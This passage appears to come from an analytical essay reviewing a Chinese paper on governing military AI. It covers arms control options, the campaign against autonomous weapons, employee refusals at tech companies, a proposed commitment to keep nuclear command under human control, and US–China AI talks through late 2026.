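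Negotiated limits are the alternative. The United States and the Soviet Union took decades to build up their channels, confidence-building measures and common rules, and some arms control scholars expect AI to take as long. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, whose 2017 article Zhu and colleagues cite, think the great powers should agree on minimum limits soon. They set out three options:

- an international treaty that limits the development of AI weapons
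- a non-binding code of military conduct that draws on international humanitarian law, the law on how states may fight
- an agreement among the major powers to limit one particular kind of AI weapon

Altmann and Sauer see advantages and drawbacks in a treaty, a code and a deal on a single weapon, and would pursue all three at once. A treaty binds its members but needs a definition that everyone accepts. A code is quicker to write, but a government can break it without breaking the law. A deal on one weapon is easier to word but doesn't cover any others.

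Another proposal is to favour defensive weapons, judged by range, ammunition and degree of autonomy. A gun that shoots down drones within a few kilometres of a base would qualify, but a drone that flies 1,000 kilometres and picks its own targets would not. Many weapons fall in between, and by the paper's own account none is purely offensive or defensive.

The authors worry that great powers want more power and will end up with offensive unmanned weapons unless they agree on restraint soon. They also point out that making AI safer could reduce accidents and still speed up the arms race, because a government that trusts its autonomous weapons will be more willing to use them, and its rivals will arm in response.

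### A ban on autonomous weapons

Campaigners want a treaty that bans fully autonomous lethal weapons. Seven non-governmental organisations met in New York on 19 October 2012 and formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which later grew to 151 organisations from 63 countries. Some of its leaders had helped win the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs, and they hoped to use the same method again. They would use the media to persuade the public that the weapons were illegal and immoral, until governments felt they had to act.

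The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. By August 2022, its members had held six meetings of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The delegations agreed that humans must keep control from a weapon's development through its use, but they still had no common definition of these weapons.

Zhu and colleagues doubt that what worked for landmines will work for autonomous weapons. Landmines are easy to define, so a treaty can say exactly what it forbids. Autonomous weapons also promise a much larger military advantage, so states are more reluctant to give them up. And the campaign against landmines had casualty figures and photographs of the injured, while nobody yet had clear evidence that autonomous weapons had caused a humanitarian disaster.

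The point about evidence is the weakest of these. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and the paper counts that ban among the campaigners' successes. But a blinding laser is easy to define and not very useful, so the case supports the paper's other two points. The paper also doesn't mention that China, Russia and the United States never joined the landmine treaty. If the same countries stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, the US–China race would go on as before.

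Governments can also deflect the pressure by saying that better technology will make autonomous weapons better able to comply with the law, or by deploying them in the deep sea, far from any civilians. The authors themselves object that a hasty total ban would hold back civilian AI and the economic growth it brings. They give no evidence for this, and much would depend on the ban's wording. A ban on software that recognises people might affect warehouse robots, but a ban on weapons that choose human targets need not.

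### Restraint by researchers and companies

AI developers can also refuse to do the work. The paper's main example is Google, which was helping the Pentagon analyse drone video under Project Maven. The contract became public in March 2018, and more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel it. On 4 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, announced that Google would not seek new work of this kind with the Pentagon once the contract expired.

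Such refusals have some force because the Pentagon relies so heavily on private companies for AI. It has to justify its work to win developers over. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for AI, and the authors see these as a basis for narrowing the gap in values between the military and the companies. In their account, the two sides gradually change each other's views and, through bargaining, reach a shared idea of acceptable work that no one designed.

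The authors expect nationalism and money to divide the developers, who are now united. Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, had argued that the United States would be in trouble if its big technology companies refused to work with the Pentagon. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, which supports the authors' prediction.

All the companies they use as examples are American. They mention no Chinese engineers who turned down military work and don't ask whether any could do so openly. If only one side's developers can refuse, that side's government will fear falling behind and look for others who will do the work.

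### Why no route wins soon, and who writes the rules

Zhu and colleagues conclude that no single approach will dominate in the short term. AI is a group of technologies with many makers and users, so no one body can govern all of it. The approaches also overlap. Campaigners and arms control experts both want to keep AI from upsetting strategic stability, while some researchers join the campaign and others join weapons programmes. They think the norms states finally accept will depend on a contest between "power politics" and "moral politics", and they leave how that contest works to later research. Their prediction is safe, since they give no date and it would fail only if one approach displaced the others.

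Chen Qi and co-authors argue that a government publishing AI principles or promising restraint may be trying to head off a ban, and may also be trying to write rules that suit it better than its rival. They therefore see the great powers' struggle over rule-making as part of their competitive strategy, most visibly between China and the United States.

There is good recent evidence for this on both sides. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Xiao (2026) reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that some in Washington took it as an answer to Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on technology supply chains. The argument itself drew mostly on American evidence, but a reader who accepts it should also apply it to Beijing's calls for governance, including those from scholars at CISS. A self-interested rule can still be a good one,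 because two countries that each want to look responsible may both accept a limit that makes them safer.

The paper's practical advice is to negotiate over particular situations instead of the technology as a whole. For example, an AI weapon might attack troops stationed near a dam, bring the dam down and drown people living downstream. States could agree on what to do in that case without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is.

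### The nuclear command proposal

In the paper's last lines, the authors write that the Chinese and US governments need to hold talks on AI, and that one possible topic is a shared commitment not to hand nuclear command and control to AI. They end by doubting that the two countries could have confidence in even basic security promises while relations keep getting worse. The proposal for a shared commitment takes up a single clause, with no suggested wording and no plan for checking compliance. No text has been found in which Chen makes this proposal alone.

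In November 2024, 20 months after the paper came out, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on the principle that nuclear weapons should always remain under human control, according to Sun Chenghao of CISS in the centre's June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues. The principle is close to the paper's, but nothing shows that the paper influenced the presidents. Shanahan had already promised much the same for the United States in 2019.

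The two commitments may also differ in scope. Nuclear command and control includes the final decision and the radars, communications and procedures that lead up to it. Suppose an AI system reads the radar data and advises a president to launch, and the president gives the order. A human has controlled the weapons, as the 2024 principle requires, but it is less clear whether the country has "handed over" command and control. If the proposal refers only to the final decision, it is nearly the same as the principle.

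The 2024 agreement addresses part of the authors' doubt, since the two presidents made the commitment despite the rivalry. The agreement provides no evidence on whether either government believes the other will keep it.

### Whether anyone could check the promise

A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether a person or a program would decide to fire the missile. Checking that would require one country to let the other examine the software in one of its most secret systems, and engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. Signatures alone are weak protection, as the Soviet Union showed when it joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons but secretly ran a huge bioweapons programme. Zhu and colleagues raise the problem of verification themselves in connection with attacks on sensors and data, which a state can carry out undetected, and say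 that solving it will take more research and wise leaders.

This promise may be easier to keep than most, because few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war. But a government might want to automate its retaliation if it fears that a surprise attack would destroy its missiles or kill its leaders before they could respond. The promise matters most in that situation and is also least reliable there, because the government would have good reason to hide the automation.

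Even if both sides keep a promise, much danger can remain. Qi Haotian, in another chapter of the report by Xiao and colleagues, notes that AI is embedded throughout the systems around a nuclear decision, so the risk is wider than "controlling the button". Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in these systems is unrealistic and that some uses may bring benefits. He proposes that the two countries examine each step of deployment and decision-making, identify its risks, and agree on red lines. That would make the promise more precise, but each side would have to discuss how its nuclear forces work, and Sun expects little openness about them in the near term.

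Su Ruolin and Jia Kai objected in 2025 that nuclear analogies hide how differently AI and nuclear technology work. Their objection has less force against the promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, because that promise concerns actual nuclear weapons and doesn't depend on AI resembling them. It does count against the arms control route, because governments can't count copies of a program the way they count missiles.

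Su and Jia also object that Cold War thinking reduces the world to two powers, which is a fair criticism of a bilateral promise. Sun suggests extending the principle to Britain, France and Russia and taking it to the United Nations. That would be an improvement, but nobody can verify the additional countries' compliance either.

### Official talks, 2024 to 2026

Chinese and American officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed the technology's risks and how to govern it globally. No second round followed for more than two years, although both governments said after their leaders met in Busan in 2025 that they would keep pursuing cooperation on AI.

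In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue and to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) traces the wording to China. The phrase refers to politics and trade as much as to weapons, so it should not be read as a nuclear commitment.

The first talks after that took place in New York on 20 September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Export controls were not on the agenda, though Beijing had long wanted to reopen the issue.

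China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Some commentators have called it the two governments' first dialogue on AI, which overlooks their earlier talks in Geneva.

Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and on a channel for AI incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still calls it artificial intelligence, and its summary of the agreement does not mention military AI or nuclear weapons.

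The White House did not define an "incident". Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, insisted the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An American official who holds that view could accept a hotline but would probably resist the kind of binding treaty that Altmann and Sauer list as an option.

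The November round was supposed to fill in the details. People close to the Chinese negotiators said time had been short in September, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. 玉渊谭天 expected the two sides to discuss what counts as a major risk, which incidents a country must report and how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

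In the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* on 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) was already proposing that later talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. News searches in early December found no report that the November round had taken place.

### The CISS–Brookings dialogue and Xiao's case

Scholars kept talking while the governments did not. CISS and Brookings have held 14 rounds of their Track 2 dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019, or about two a year, according to Xiao and colleagues. Each side has published research reports, and the project has produced three reports on terminology. Work on terminology can prevent a false agreement. If one country uses "autonomous weapon" for anything that selects its own targets, and the other uses it only for a weapon that nobody can switch off, they could sign the same ban but forbid different things.

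It is not clear whether Chen took part. CISS's short account of the dialogue names no participants, and he did not write for the June 2026 report, which draws on the talks. His experience running the Carnegie–Tsinghua dialogue and his post at CISS make it plausible that he attended some of the Brookings rounds, but do not show that he did.

His colleague Xiao makes the fullest recent case for cooperation. She would have the two governments begin with misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors, such as cyberattacks on power grids or the making of biological weapons. They could also compare how they test advanced models and report failures. They could work on AI's effects on society too, such as harm to children and lost jobs, which she thinks may be the least politically sensitive area. For emergencies, she suggests that agencies in each country first name contact points,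 which could later grow into a fuller crisis channel.

Zhu and colleagues chose one of the most secret subjects the two countries could discuss, while Xiao starts with threats from third parties, which the countries can discuss without revealing much about their own weapons. Her plan is easier to begin and fits the September agreement better. It would do less about the arms race, since two governments can share warnings about criminal hackers and still rush untested weapons into service. Her contact points might reduce the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, but only if officials believe what the other side tells them.

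Xiao also discusses Beijing more frankly than the 2023 paper did. She writes that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue and has let the United States shape much of it. She thinks progress depends on a minimum of trust, and advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they meet. Washington's new licensing rule for remote access to AI chips took effect on 19 November, the month the next round was due.
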